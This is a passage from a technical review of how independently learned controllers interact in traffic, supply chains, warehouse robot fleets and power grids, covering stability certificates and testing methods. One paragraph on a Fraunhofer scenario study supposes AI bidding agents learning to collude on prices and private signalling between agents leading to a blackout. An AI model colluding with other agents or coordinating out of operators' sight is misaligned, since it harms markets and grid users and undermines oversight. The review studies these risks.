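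The simulation supports the first part of this argument better than the second. It shows that common algorithms can fail on an easy problem. But a company could train one policy for its whole fleet on recorded traffic and freeze it before use, or keep using ordinary navigation software, instead of letting each vehicle learn separately by trying routes at random on public roads. Psarou and colleagues also expect the difficulties to grow with the size of the network, but a result from their own group is evidence against this.

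In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör, with three possible routes for each journey. After 1,000 days, automated vehicles, each with its own learning algorithm, replaced 377 of the drivers. The vehicles trained for 3,000 days while the remaining human drivers kept their habits fixed, and then both groups learned for another 2,000 days.

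With rewards based on their own travel times, the automated vehicles became 4.57% faster and the remaining human drivers 0.70% slower. Traffic as a whole became 0.96% faster. The automated vehicles gained by crowding onto the best routes, which pushed some human drivers onto worse ones. These effects were small, and there was no sign of a breakdown.

Rewarding the vehicles for everyone's travel time made them 23.06% slower and the human drivers only 0.27% faster. One vehicle's choice has little effect on an average over many others, so the reward probably gave each vehicle almost no information about whether it had chosen well. The effect of each choice was easier to detect under the Nashville policy, because its reward covered only the short line of cars directly behind the vehicle. Including other people in the reward therefore helps only if a controller can detect its own effect on them.

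The best algorithm also depends on the network. In *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025), IQL earned the highest reward of the algorithms compared for 20 self-interested vehicles in a simulated part of Ingolstadt, although it had failed on the two-route network. In a simulation of Manhattan, automated vehicles reached their destinations sooner than human drivers, but their advantage shrank as their share of traffic rose from 12.5% to 20%. A company that tested a small fleet would therefore overestimate the benefit of a large one.

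## Logistics: ordering agents and mixed robot fleets

Orders pass up a supply chain much as dips in speed pass back along a line of cars. A shop orders from a wholesaler, which orders from a factory, and each usually sees only its own customer's orders. Small changes in sales can then become large swings in orders further up the chain, which is known as the *bullwhip effect*. *The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, says that executives at Procter & Gamble coined the term after noticing that families bought nappies at a fairly constant rate while wholesalers' orders varied widely.

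### How sensible orders become large swings

Suppose customers normally buy 100 cases a week and deliveries take two weeks. A retailer forecasts sales by averaging the last five weeks. Each week it orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to two weeks of forecast sales.

One week, customers buy 110 cases. The average rises by 2 and the target by 4, so the retailer orders 110 cases to replace what it sold and 4 more to reach the new target, for a total of 114. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls by 4, and the retailer orders 96.

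The wholesaler uses the same rule but sees only the retailer's orders. The order for 114 raises its average by 2.8 and its target by 5.6, so it orders 119.6. When the order for 96 arrives, it orders 88.8. One week of 10 extra sales has made the wholesaler's orders vary by about 31 cases, although both companies followed a reasonable rule.

If d(t) is the sales in week t, L the delivery time and p the number of weeks in the average, the retailer's order is

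q(t) = (1 + L/p) d(t) − (L/p) d(t − p).

When sales vary independently from week to week, the variance of the orders divided by the variance of sales is therefore

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

With L = 2 and p = 5, the ratio is 2.12 for the retailer. Applying the rule a second time gives 5.12 for the wholesaler. Chen and colleagues proved a general lower bound for the second stage, which here is 2.12², or about 4.49.

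The chain is also not string stable. If sales rise and fall in a regular cycle of any length, this rule never makes the swing smaller. The worst case is a ten-week cycle, where the swing grows by a factor of 1.8 at each stage and more than tenfold over four stages.

A retailer that never changed its target would order exactly what it sold and amplify nothing, but it would run short after a lasting rise in sales. Averaging over ten weeks instead of five cuts the retailer's ratio to 1.48, but the retailer is then slower to notice a lasting rise. Giving the wholesaler the retailer's sales data cuts the second-stage ratio from 5.12 to 3.88. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) cites a proof that ordering up to a target amplifies for every demand pattern and delivery time when the forecast is a moving average or simple exponential smoothing.

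Longer chains and delivery times make the effect much larger. Arief (2026), in *deepbullwhip*, simulated a four-stage supply chain for computer chips in which order variance grew 427-fold on average. The severity differed by a factor of 155 between artificial demand and real chip sales, so the 427-fold figure is not an estimate for the real industry.

### The beer game

Most experiments on the bullwhip effect use the *beer game*, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. They cannot communicate, only the retailer sees customer demand, and everyone pays for holding stock and for filling orders late. Human players reliably produce the bullwhip effect, partly because they overlook goods they have ordered but not yet received.

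Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, gave one of the four roles in the supply chain to a reinforcement learning agent and had its teammates follow fixed formulas. The agent saw only its own company's data during play, but its training used the cost of the whole chain. When its teammates ordered up to fixed targets, its orders were close to optimal. When they ordered the way people do, it performed significantly better than it would have by ordering up to a fixed target.

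The paper also explains why training every agent on its own costs can fail. In a common version of the game, only the retailer pays for shortages. The other three players pay only for stock, so each does best by ordering nothing. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues left the study of teams with several learned agents for later work.

### Language models in every role

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had language models play all four roles. Each agent saw only its own company's situation. The table gives total costs for a 25-week game, with 30 runs for each set of agents. The spread is the standard deviation as a share of the average.

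| Players | Average cost | Spread between runs | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six student teams | 6,239 | – | 14,755 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, no special training | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini, no special training | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B, no special training | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained jointly | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |
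| Qwen-3 4B, trained separately | more than 1,585 | – | – |

(The paper prints 6,739 for the students, but the six costs it lists average 6,239. Both figures leave out a seventh team, which ran up a cost of almost 80,000.)

The two trained versions come closest in this literature to testing independent training. In the joint version, one model learned from the decisions of all four roles, and a copy of it then ran each company. In the separate version, each of four models learned to run one company from that company's own costs. The separately trained agents did worse than agents with no special training and still placed extreme orders late in the game.

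Long and colleagues conclude that training each company's model on that company's own costs does not lead to a stable chain. But the best joint version also scored each decision by the costs of the company that made it, so pooling all the experience in one model may have mattered more than the reward. Pooling let the model learn from every role and from four times as many decisions. The separately trained models also had more in common than rival companies' models would, since one team trained them all from the same starting model.

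The untrained agents also ordered different amounts when the same game was repeated, a weakness Long and colleagues call *agent bullwhip*. Even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, orders varied modestly between runs at the retailer and much more widely further up the chain. Taking the most common of 10 or even 100 answers for each order did not help.

A simplified model in the paper shows how this randomness grows. Suppose each company's stock target varies at random with variance σ². A target that is one case too high adds a case to this week's order and removes one from the next, so the retailer's orders have a variance of 2σ² even if sales are constant. The wholesaler treats these changes as real demand, amplifies them and adds its own randomness. With a two-week delivery time and a forecast that gives the newest order a weight of 0.2, each stage multiplies the variance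 it receives by at least 2.6. The factory's orders then have a variance of at least 56σ².

Telling every agent the current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis helped an older model but made the newer ones do worse than with current demand alone. The spending limit needed no training or shared data, but setting one requires a good idea of future demand.

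### Newer agents and simpler rules

Outperforming students is a weak test, because a simple ordering formula can do it too. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) compared such formulas with three small language models, none specially trained for the task, in a four-company supply chain. The agents could post public messages, which they used mostly to share their orders, stock and forecasts.

Order variance was still 7 to 25 times demand variance at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the supplier. With a textbook ordering rule, it was about 6 to 7 times at the retailer and 41 to 120 times at the supplier. Two of the models often ordered nothing for a while and then placed a large order, although the game had no fixed cost per order that would justify this. The averages are rough, since each covers only three games of 12 periods. When Amar repeated one game with the same customer demand, the supplier's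 ratio went from 8 to 134.

Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested larger models on a supply chain that imports goods through a port. A typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port for three days. One model ran all four companies as separate agents. The agents had no special training and could not see one another's stock data, but they all received the same warnings. The table shows average costs over ten demand sequences.

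| Who placed the orders | Cost in normal weather | Change in expected cost from the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-target rule | 593 | −2 |
| Rule imitating human players | 1,284 | −6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 |

All four models produced lower costs than the rule imitating people but higher costs than the fixed-target rule. Only the increases over the fixed-target rule for Opus and Sonnet are large enough to rule out chance.

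The extra cost came partly from a common-mode response, in which several companies stocked up at once. Under the two rules, only the importer built up extra stock, because only the importer receives goods through the port. In three of the four language-model chains, the retailer and wholesaler also stocked up noticeably. In a separate simulation of the fixed-target rule, the warnings raised costs by about 1 when only the importer added the recommended stock, but by 63 when all four companies did, because the companies nearer the customer drained the importer's stock before the port closed.

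*Making a Case for Research Collaboration Between Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research* (2025) states that the dynamics of self-interested learning agents in supply chains are not yet understood. The later experiments only partly explain these dynamics, and none of them put models from different developers in the same chain, as would happen if a retailer and its supplier each bought their own ordering agent.

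### Deadlock between robots

Robots that share a warehouse floor can block one another. Suppose two makers' robots use a corridor too narrow for two to pass. Maker A's robots let eastbound traffic go first, and maker B's let westbound traffic go first. Either fleet works alone, but when both use the corridor, an eastbound robot from A and a westbound robot from B can both enter and get stuck.

When an eastbound robot from A meets a westbound robot from B, both enter the corridor and stop nose to nose. When a westbound robot from A meets an eastbound robot from B, both wait at their ends of the corridor. Each case is a *deadlock*, in which each robot waits for the other and neither can proceed. The cause is the same mismatch of conventions that lowered scores between unfamiliar partners in cooperative games.

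Suppose each maker adds a rule that a blocked robot backs out, waits ten seconds and tries again. The first pair back out, wait, and meet in the middle again. This is a *livelock*, in which the robots keep moving but make no progress. Two robots with the same fixed delay could repeat the cycle indefinitely, but waiting a random time would usually end it.

### What the interface standards cover

The usual remedy is to have one program control which robots enter the corridor. VDA 5050, a voluntary standard from the German car and machinery industries, defines the messages between such a program, called the fleet control, and robots from different makers. The fleet control sends each robot a route as a series of points and links, and the robot reports its position and status. The fleet control can prevent the deadlock by releasing the corridor to one robot at a time. A robot that loses its connection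 continues to the last point released to it, so the fleet control has to keep that stretch reserved while the robot is out of contact.

VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026) lists detecting and resolving deadlocks as a task of the fleet control but doesn't specify how to do it. The fleet control's supplier also decides how to handle routing, priorities and congestion. The standard sets no safety requirements. Each robot's maker remains in charge of how the robot finds its position and drives.

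Some robots plan their own paths between points. VDA (2026) describes version 3.0, released in April 2026, as the first to account for key characteristics of these robots. It includes optional messages that let the fleet control answer a robot's requests, such as a request to enter a restricted zone. These messages give the fleet control some influence over robots whose exact paths it does not choose.

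Open-RMF, an open-source platform, assigns tasks and coordinates movement between robot fleets. A program called a fleet adapter connects each maker's robots to the platform. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (2025) describes a system in which Open-RMF assigns the tasks, while data-driven controllers on the robots handle obstacles, pedestrians and encounters with other robots. Two robots from different makers could therefore still meet at close range without their learned controllers having trained together.

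Reserving space prevents collisions and head-on deadlocks but can slow traffic. If a robot takes 20 seconds to cross the corridor, letting in one at a time limits traffic to 180 crossings an hour. Robots travelling in the same direction could safely follow one another at five-second intervals, which would allow 720. Reservations also work only for traffic that obeys them. *An Industrial Perspective on Multi-Agent Decision Making for Interoperable Robot Navigation* (van Duijkeren, Palmieri and colleagues, 2023) describes sites where robots share space with people, manually driven vehicles and older automated ones.

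Tests of better remedies are at an early stage. *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (2026) presents a mediator that can transfer authority between machines when they are heading for a deadlock. The mediator prevented a deadlock in a simulation with two autonomous machines, and again when the researchers ran the same scenario over the VDA 5050 interface. They set the intervention thresholds by hand, assumed that the mediator never fails, and left measurements of deadlock rates and throughput to future work.

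## Design rules that let each controller be checked separately

A developer cannot test a controller with neighbours that nobody has built yet. A system operator could instead require each developer to prove that its own controller meets a condition, chosen so that the grid is guaranteed to be stable if every controller meets it. Proving that each controller is stable alone is not enough. Huang, Häberle and colleagues (2026) review stronger conditions in *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems*. Their examples are hand-designed inverter controls, but the conditions concern only how a device responds to its inputs, so they can also apply to a learned policy.

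### The small-gain condition

The *gain* of a component is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a signal. If two components with gains γ₁ and γ₂ form a loop, the small-gain condition is

γ₁γ₂ < 1.

A disturbance then comes back smaller after each trip round the loop. If the product is 0.75, the effects of all the trips add up to at most 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 4 times the original disturbance.

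Take two controllers that disturb each other's quantities, as in the earlier example, but with side effects of different strengths:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + a x₂
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + b x₁

The two gains are the sizes of a and b, ignoring their signs. The eigenvalues are −1 ± √(ab).

| a | b | Product of gains | Small-gain test | Eigenvalues | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Passes | −0.13 and −1.87 | Settles |
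| 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | Fails | −1 ± 1.22i | Settles |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Fails | 0.22 and −2.22 | Grows |

The second row shows that the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The pairs in the last two rows have the same gains and differ only in the sign of b, so a test based on gains alone must reject both.

In return, a pair that passes the test stays stable however old its measurements are, because a delay changes when a signal arrives but not its size. But many useful controllers cannot pass. A controller with integral action, for example, has unlimited gain for a steady error because its correction keeps building. *Decentralized Small Gain and Phase Stability Conditions for Grid-Forming Converters* (2025) reports that grid-forming inverters, which set their own voltage and frequency instead of following the grid's, face a similar obstacle because they have high gain at low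 frequencies.

In a network, the grid's own gain times the largest gain of any controller must stay below one. Where several plants share one connection point, their responses add up, so *Decentralized Impedance Specifications for Grid-Connected Converters* (2026) divides the limit into shares that sum to at most one. If the grid's gain is 0.5, the plants' combined gain must stay below 2, and ten plants with equal shares must each stay below 0.2. An eleventh plant could then connect only if the others gave up part of their shares or the operator had reserved part of the limit.

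### Passivity

A component is *passive* if it never gives out more energy than it has received and stored. Resistors, inductors and capacitors are passive, and so are ordinary power lines. If V is the stored energy, u the input and y the output, passivity means that

dV/dt ≤ uy.

For a device on a grid, u could be the voltage and y the current it draws, so that uy is the power flowing in. When two passive components form a loop, the first one's output is the second one's input, and the second one's output returns with its sign reversed. That gives u₂ = y₁ and u₁ = −y₂, so

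d(V₁ + V₂)/dt ≤ u₁y₁ + u₂y₂ = −y₂y₁ + y₁y₂ = 0.

The total stored energy cannot grow, so an oscillation cannot grow either. If one component also loses energy at every frequency, as wires with resistance do, the oscillation dies out. This holds for any number of devices, so nobody has to divide a limit among them.

At any single frequency, a passive device has a resistance of zero or more, and its current stays within a quarter of a cycle of the voltage. A delay can make a controller break this rule. Suppose a controller draws current in proportion to the voltage, as a resistor does, but acts 0.1 seconds late. At 2.5 hertz, that delay is a quarter of a cycle. Between 2.5 and 7.5 hertz, the controller has negative resistance and adds energy to oscillations. With a delay of 0.15 milliseconds, this range would be about 1,700 to 5,000 hertz.

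Some controllers are non-passive because of their purpose. For example, a battery that charges at constant power has negative resistance under slow changes. *Plug-and-Play Stability Certificates Compliant with Black-Box Models of Devices* (Vorobev, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2026) notes that practical inverter controls are often non-passive, especially at low frequencies, so a strict passivity rule could exclude designs that work well.

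Rules for grid-forming inverters therefore tend to require passivity only in certain ranges. Huang and colleagues list three.

| Body | Where the inverter should be passive |
|---|---|
| NERC | 0–300 hertz |
| UNIFI, a US research consortium | About 4–40 hertz, with low gain from 10 to 40 |
| Fingrid, the Finnish system operator | 0–47 and 53–250 hertz |

The gap in Fingrid's frequency ranges surrounds the grid's own frequency of 50 hertz, where a study cited by Huang and colleagues found a typical grid-forming inverter to be non-passive. If the ranges refer to the voltage and current waves themselves, as the gap suggests, slow swings in the size of the voltage fall inside it. The April 2026 swing in the Eastern Interconnection had a period of four and a half seconds, so it would appear within a quarter of a hertz of the grid frequency, and a rule with such a gap would not have covered it.

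Engineers can also relax the condition by letting a device fall short of passivity if the grid dissipates enough energy to compensate, though the plants then have to share that surplus. Another way is to transform the measurements before testing them. *Dynamic Passivity Multipliers for Plug-and-Play Stability Certificates of Converter-Dominated Grids* (2026) applies one agreed transformation to every device and every line, then checks each alone. Vorobev and colleagues use a related method that needs only a device's measured response, so the maker can keep its code secret. A certified device can connect anywhere on a grid of any layout, provided the ratio of resistance to inductive reactance stays within a set range on every line. They checked this in simulations of a 39-node grid in many configurations. *Next-Generation Grid Codes* (2026) proposes adding conditions of this kind, set separately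 for each device, to the connection rules.

### Neural controllers with a built-in gain limit

A neural network is harder to certify after training. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025), in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification...*, note that deciding stability for a closed loop with a neural network is NP-hard in general, even if the network has one neuron, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their method searches for a proof of stability for one fixed controller on a system with known equations.

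*Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (Saccani, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) avoids this difficulty by building the gain limit into the neural network. The paper covers systems whose units can join and leave, such as microgrids. Each unit already has a hand-designed controller, and these controllers keep the system stable after any permitted change. A neural controller in each unit adds corrections to improve the response.

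The neural controller predicts the next measurement with a model and responds only to the difference between prediction and measurement. If the model is exact, the prediction already includes the effects of the controller's own actions, so the difference contains only outside disturbances. The neural controllers then form no feedback loop with the grid, and they are safe as long as their combined gain is finite. Errors in the model bring the loop back, and a small-gain condition limits it:

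e(g + 1)r < 1.

Here e is the gain of the model's error, g the gain of the grid with its hand-designed controllers, and r the combined gain of the neural controllers.

The neural controllers also send signals to their neighbours, which creates loops among the controllers. If two controllers each amplify the other's signal by a factor of 1.2, both have a finite gain, but the signal grows by 44% on every round trip. Saccani and colleagues therefore write that for distributed controllers, "local stability or gain guarantees are not sufficient".

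Their solution starts with a combined limit for all the neural controllers and derives each unit's limit from the strength of its connections. For a six-unit microgrid in which the best-connected units have three neighbours, a combined limit of 1 allows each unit a gain of up to 0.289. A second version uses information about the whole network and allows 0.295, but a change to any part of the network can then require new limits for every unit. With the first version, only units whose connections changed may need new limits, and no existing unit needs retraining. A controller stays within its limit whatever values its trained weights take, so it is safe even when only partly trained.

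The simulation began with five units running together, then a sixth joined, the load rose and one unit left. Compared with the hand-designed controllers alone, the neural controllers cut the peak voltage deviation by 56% to 60% after each event. The total squared error over the next 0.4 seconds fell by more than 70% after the load rose and after the unit left, but by only 15% after the sixth unit joined. The left-hand side of the condition above came to 0.0085. The paper gives r as 10 in this calculation, but the result matches the value of 25 used in the simulation. The check applies only while voltages stay within 10 volts of their targets, as they did in these runs.

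The guarantee assumes that the hand-designed controllers already handle units joining and leaving, which is a large part of the difficulty on a real grid. In the experiment, the neural controllers were trained together, and their training included the unit that joined later. But the stability proof does not depend on how they were trained, so competing companies could in principle train theirs separately if they all used this construction, exchanged the required signals and kept to their assigned limits. The experiment does not show how much performance they would lose by doing so.

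### Replacing a neural controller in service

Developers will want to retrain controllers as conditions change, and switching between two stable controllers can itself cause instability. Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, give a condition for switching safely. A new controller with gain m may take over only if

g(m + 1)|x| ≤ r,

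where g is the gain of the system being controlled, |x| is its present deviation from the target, and r is now a budget for this update. The budgets must shrink over time so that even an unlimited number of updates adds only a finite disturbance.

Suppose g is 2 and the budget is 3. If the deviation is 0.5, the new controller may have a gain of up to 2. If the deviation is 1.5 or more, no new controller qualifies and the old one stays in use. The designer can try to update at fixed times or wait until the deviation is small enough.

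The two simulations were small. In one, two robots passed through a narrow gap, and updating the controller cut the average cost by 35% compared with a controller trained once in advance, or by 40% when sudden extra disturbances were added. In the other, one robot followed a circular path around two moving obstacles, and updating the controller again lowered the cost. Each figure covers 50 runs.

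The proof assumes a system that is already stable, a known upper bound on its gain and an exact model. The researchers leave model errors to future work. If two companies update controllers on the same grid, each company's controller is part of the system that the other controls, so an update by one can change g for the other. The companies would have to agree on a bound that covers all permitted updates, or take turns updating and measure g again.

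### Certificates for string stability

*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different form of the small-gain condition. Each unit has a function that measures how far it is from its target. At the next step, the function's value must be no more than a weighted sum of the current values for the unit and its neighbours, plus an allowance for outside disturbances. The weights for each unit must add up to less than one. For example, a unit with a weight of 0.6 for itself and 0.15 for each of two neighbours has a sum of 0.9. If no unit's sum exceeds 0.9, the largest value in the network shrinks by at least 10% per step once disturbances stop, however many units there are.

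Neural networks learn these measures together with the weights and the controllers. A verification program then searches for a case that breaks the condition. If it finds one, the researchers add similar cases to the training data and train again. They repeat this until the program finds none.

The method was tested in simulations of up to 50 vehicles, 50 inverters and 20 drones. The next table gives the worst ratio of a vehicle's speed swings to those of the vehicle ahead, for a disturbance that repeats every 15 seconds.

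| Controller | Disturbance of 4 m/s | Disturbance of 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Original learned policy | 1.001 | 4.606 |
| Earlier certification method | 0.995 | 1.116 |
| New method | 0.993 | 0.993 |

A test with the smaller disturbance would have suggested that the original policy was almost string stable.

The method handles large groups by checking one representative of each set of identical units. For 50 vehicles, training and checking took about 18 minutes, but the full procedure had not finished after four hours. Much of this saving would disappear with vehicles from competing makers, because they are not identical. The proof also assumes a limited range of operating conditions and a known bound on how sharply the real system can respond.

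Different makers could still use the underlying condition. Each maker would have to publish its measure, because its neighbours' conditions refer to that measure, but it could keep its policy secret. Cars could also join the back of a certified line without new checks on the cars ahead, which don't respond to them. But inverters on a shared power line affect one another in both directions, so adding one could invalidate the existing certificates.

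### Simple operating limits

Cruder rules limit what a controller may do, regardless of its policy. They need little or no modelling, and an outsider can often check them from measurements.

A *ramp limit* restricts how fast output may change. In the earlier example, 600 megawatts of batteries respond to a 300-megawatt shortage using figures two minutes old. Without a limit, the grid swings between a shortage and a surplus of 300 megawatts. With a limit of 20% of capacity per minute, the rate in TenneT's abandoned proposal, the batteries change their output by 120 megawatts a minute. They keep changing their output for two minutes after the shortage ends, so the swings still reach 240 megawatts each way. A 5% limit would reduce the swings to 60 megawatts, but doubling the number of batteries would raise that to 120 megawatts. The limit for each unit therefore has to tighten as more units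 connect.

*Deadbands* work better if they differ between units. If the thresholds of those 600 megawatts are spread evenly between shortages of 0 and 1,200 megawatts, the batteries together supply half of whatever shortage the figures show. The shortage then falls from 300 megawatts to 150, rises to 225, falls to 188, and eventually settles at 200. The oscillation dies out, but the operator's reserves must still cover two-thirds of the original shortage.

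*Assigned response speeds* can separate only a few groups. If response times can range from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds and each group must be five times slower than the last, six groups fit. With the factor of 22 needed in the strongly coupled example, three fit. Thousands of devices would have to share each speed, and the limit on total gain would still apply within each group.

*Randomised delays* break up common-mode responses. If 1,000 megawatts of batteries are all set to start charging at midnight, a random delay of up to ten minutes turns the jump into a rise of about 100 megawatts a minute. The units must draw their delays independently, since copies of one program with the same random seed would all choose the same delay. In a feedback loop, the delay makes each controller act on older measurements, which can lower the maximum safe gain.

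A *fallback mode* replaces the learned policy with a simple rule when something looks wrong. Suppose the three controllers with gains of 0.8 on a shared line each halve their gain when they detect a growing oscillation. The total gain falls from 2.4 to 1.2 and the voltage settles quickly. If only two do, the total is 1.6 and the oscillation still dies out. If only one does, the total is exactly 2 and the oscillation continues at a constant size.

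The fallback has to be safe when all the controllers use it at once. When the Virginia data centres switched to backup power, the move made sense for each building alone but not for all of them together. Reducing a controller's gain is usually safer than disconnecting, because the plant keeps supplying or drawing power.

### The costs of separate checks

Rules that allow for many future controllers make the present system slower to correct errors. Suppose an operator plans for 20 controllers on a line and limits each to a gain of 0.05. While only two are connected, they remove 10% of a voltage error per step and take 22 steps to bring a 10-volt error below 1 volt. Two controllers designed to work together, each with a gain of 0.5, would remove the whole error in one step.

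Separate checks can also reject or undervalue useful devices. Huang and colleagues note that grid-forming inverters can strengthen the grid and stabilise their neighbours, but a test that treats each inverter alone does not measure this benefit. Counting these inverters as part of the grid makes the test less strict for the others, but the guarantee then depends on the grid-forming inverters staying connected. More precise tests reject fewer stable designs but take more computation and are harder to interpret. Vorobev and colleagues found that their certificate was only modestly stricter than necessary in realistic settings.

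The guarantees also depend on the accuracy of the network model behind them. Huang and colleagues simulated three grid-forming inverters on a nine-node grid, two of which always met the full conditions. After a small rise in load, the grid stayed stable when the third inverter also met them, but became unstable when it met only the conditions from a simpler model that ignores fast changes in line currents. The full conditions limit each inverter's gain according to the strength of the lines around it, so a short new line nearby could put an inverter over its limit even if nobody changed its settings. Vorobev and colleagues model lines as resistance and inductance only, so their certificate as it stands does not cover lines with series capacitors, like those in South Texas.

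One party that breaks the rules can remove the guarantee of stability for everyone. If ten controllers on a line each have a gain of 0.19, the total is 1.9 and the line is stable. If one owner doubles its gain to respond faster, the total rises past the limit to 2.09 and the voltage oscillates, although the other nine still comply. Keeping a quarter of the limit in reserve would have absorbed this change, but it would also have slowed the response. Older plants can cause the same problem without breaking any rule, because many connected before such rules existed.

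Learned controllers make compliance harder to check from outside. Measurements cover only the conditions tested, and a policy's gain may be higher in others. A built-in gain limit covers every condition, but to confirm it, an inspector would have to see how the network was built and probably its weights, then repeat the check after every software update that could change either.

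## Testing for collective instability before and after connection

A system operator that cannot inspect a controller's design can still test how the controller behaves with neighbouring ones. Cheap tests come first because they narrow down which cases need expensive ones. Operators already use most of these methods on conventional controls, but several are still only proposals for learned controllers.

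### Scenario analysis

Before any model exists, an operator can list the controllers that will act on a system, what each measures and how its actions reach the others. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, which the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS completed in December 2025, does this for an imagined grid with AI agents at four levels: homes, companies that pool the equipment of many homes, national control centres and cross-border lines.

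In its herding scenario, several trading programs buy power in response to a favourable forecast of renewable output. Their orders raise the price, programs that follow price trends buy more, and news of the rise attracts other buyers, until a shock makes the price collapse. The trigger is questionable, since a forecast of plentiful wind would normally lower the price. However, a false report of a shortage could start the same sequence. In other scenarios, rival bidding programs learn to match each other's price rises, or a mix of trend-following, contrarian and manipulative programs produces repeated price bubbles. The last scenario is the blackout that follows private signalling between agents.

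The study also draws on a literature review and a second case, about welfare payments, to identify 17 risks in seven categories: communication, early errors that persist, harmful patterns that agents settle into, agents leaving the system, coalitions, shared resources, and complexity. One risk is that a system behaves unsafely even though each of its agents is safe on its own.

The study describes possible scenarios but does not estimate how often they would occur. The researchers write that it is not comprehensive, and they leave prevention to later work. They also caution that the pattern of links between agents indicates what kind of effect to expect but does not predict the effect itself. An operator would therefore have to turn each scenario into a quantitative test. To test for herding, the operator could send the same wrong forecast to every battery controller in a simulation and measure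 how far the grid's imbalance overshoots.

### Frequency scanning

The next step needs a device's response but no knowledge of its design. The *impedance* of a device or a grid at a given frequency is the ratio of voltage to current at that frequency, together with the angle between them. Das, Saravana and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on IBR Penetrated Power System Stability Analysis Using Frequency Scanning*, describe the usual way to measure it:

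1. Run the system, normally in simulation, until it is steady.
2. Add a small sine wave of one frequency to the voltage or current. The wave must stand out from the noise but be small enough that the response stays proportional to it.
3. Measure the voltage and current at that frequency and divide them: Z(f) = V(f) / I(f).
4. Repeat at the next frequency.

Injecting one frequency at a time from 0 to 120 hertz, in half-hertz steps, takes about 240 injections. Injecting many frequencies at once is faster but makes the responses harder to separate, and Das and colleagues cite evidence that single frequencies work better on manufacturers' black-box models.

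The engineer then divides the grid's impedance by the device's:

L(f) = Z_grid(f) / Z_device(f).

The actual current equals the current the device would send into an ideally strong grid, divided by 1 + L. If L equals −1 at some frequency, the divisor is zero and an oscillation can sustain itself. The *Nyquist test* also covers oscillations that grow. At each frequency L has a size and an angle, so its values across all frequencies trace a curve on a plane. If the device is stable on an ideal grid and the grid is stable without the device, the two are stable together exactly when the curve does not encircle the point −1.

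Suppose that at 8 hertz the grid's impedance is 3 ohms and a solar farm's is 5 ohms, with angles 180 degrees apart. L is then −0.6. If the curve doesn't cross the negative axis anywhere else, it does not encircle −1 and the farm is stable. The table shows what happens when the impedances change in size but their angles stay the same.

| Case | Grid (ohms) | Solar farms (ohms) | L at 8 hertz | Result |
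|---|---|---|---|---|
| One farm | 3 | 5 | −0.6 | Stable |
| One farm, after a line outage | 4.5 | 5 | −0.9 | Stable, with little margin |
| Two identical farms at the same point | 3 | 2.5 | −1.2 | Oscillation grows |
| One farm, in weak sunlight | 3 | 2.8 | −1.07 | Oscillation grows |

Each farm passes alone in full sun, but two farms side by side have half the impedance of one, so the pair fails.

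### Why a scan can mislead

As the weak-sunlight case shows, a scan describes a device only near the operating point where engineers made the scan. Chaudhuri (2024), in *IBR-driven Sub-synchronous Oscillation (SSO)*, shows that one conventional inverter plant at full output responded differently on each grid in a range from very weak to fairly strong. Chaudhuri also estimated a simulated plant's behaviour from injected signals at three operating points, accurately at two and inaccurately at the third.

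The curve's distance from −1 can also mislead. Three-phase equipment has two linked components of voltage and current, so its impedance is a two-by-two matrix, and engineers plot the two eigenvalues of the resulting L. *Generalized Nyquist Criterion Limitations and Misconceptions for Frequency Domain Stability Analysis* (Yazdani and Lotfifard, 2026) confirms that this plot correctly shows whether the modelled system is stable. But the usual safety margins assume that any error in the model affects both components equally and adds no new link between them, which is rare in practice.

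The earlier pair of controllers with side effects a and b shows why eigenvalues are a poor measure of safety. Their eigenvalues are −1 ± √(ab). If a is 20 and b is 0, both eigenvalues are −1, as if neither controller disturbed the other. But if b is really 0.05, one eigenvalue rises to 0 and the deviations no longer die out. Yazdani and Lotfifard recommend μ-analysis, a method for finding the smallest change of a specified kind that would make the system unstable.

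The grid can also be in many configurations. *Special Studies*, a set of slides from ESIG, an association of grid engineers, points out that five lines, each either in or out of service, give 2⁵ = 32 configurations to scan. ESIG treats scans as a way to choose the critical cases, and says that all final conclusions must come from fully detailed simulations of those cases.

### Detailed simulation with sealed models

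An electromagnetic transient simulation calculates the voltage and current waves themselves, in steps of microseconds. It can run a manufacturer's actual control code, supplied as a file that others can run but not read. Unlike a scan, it includes large disturbances, equipment reaching its limits, protective trips and switches between control modes.

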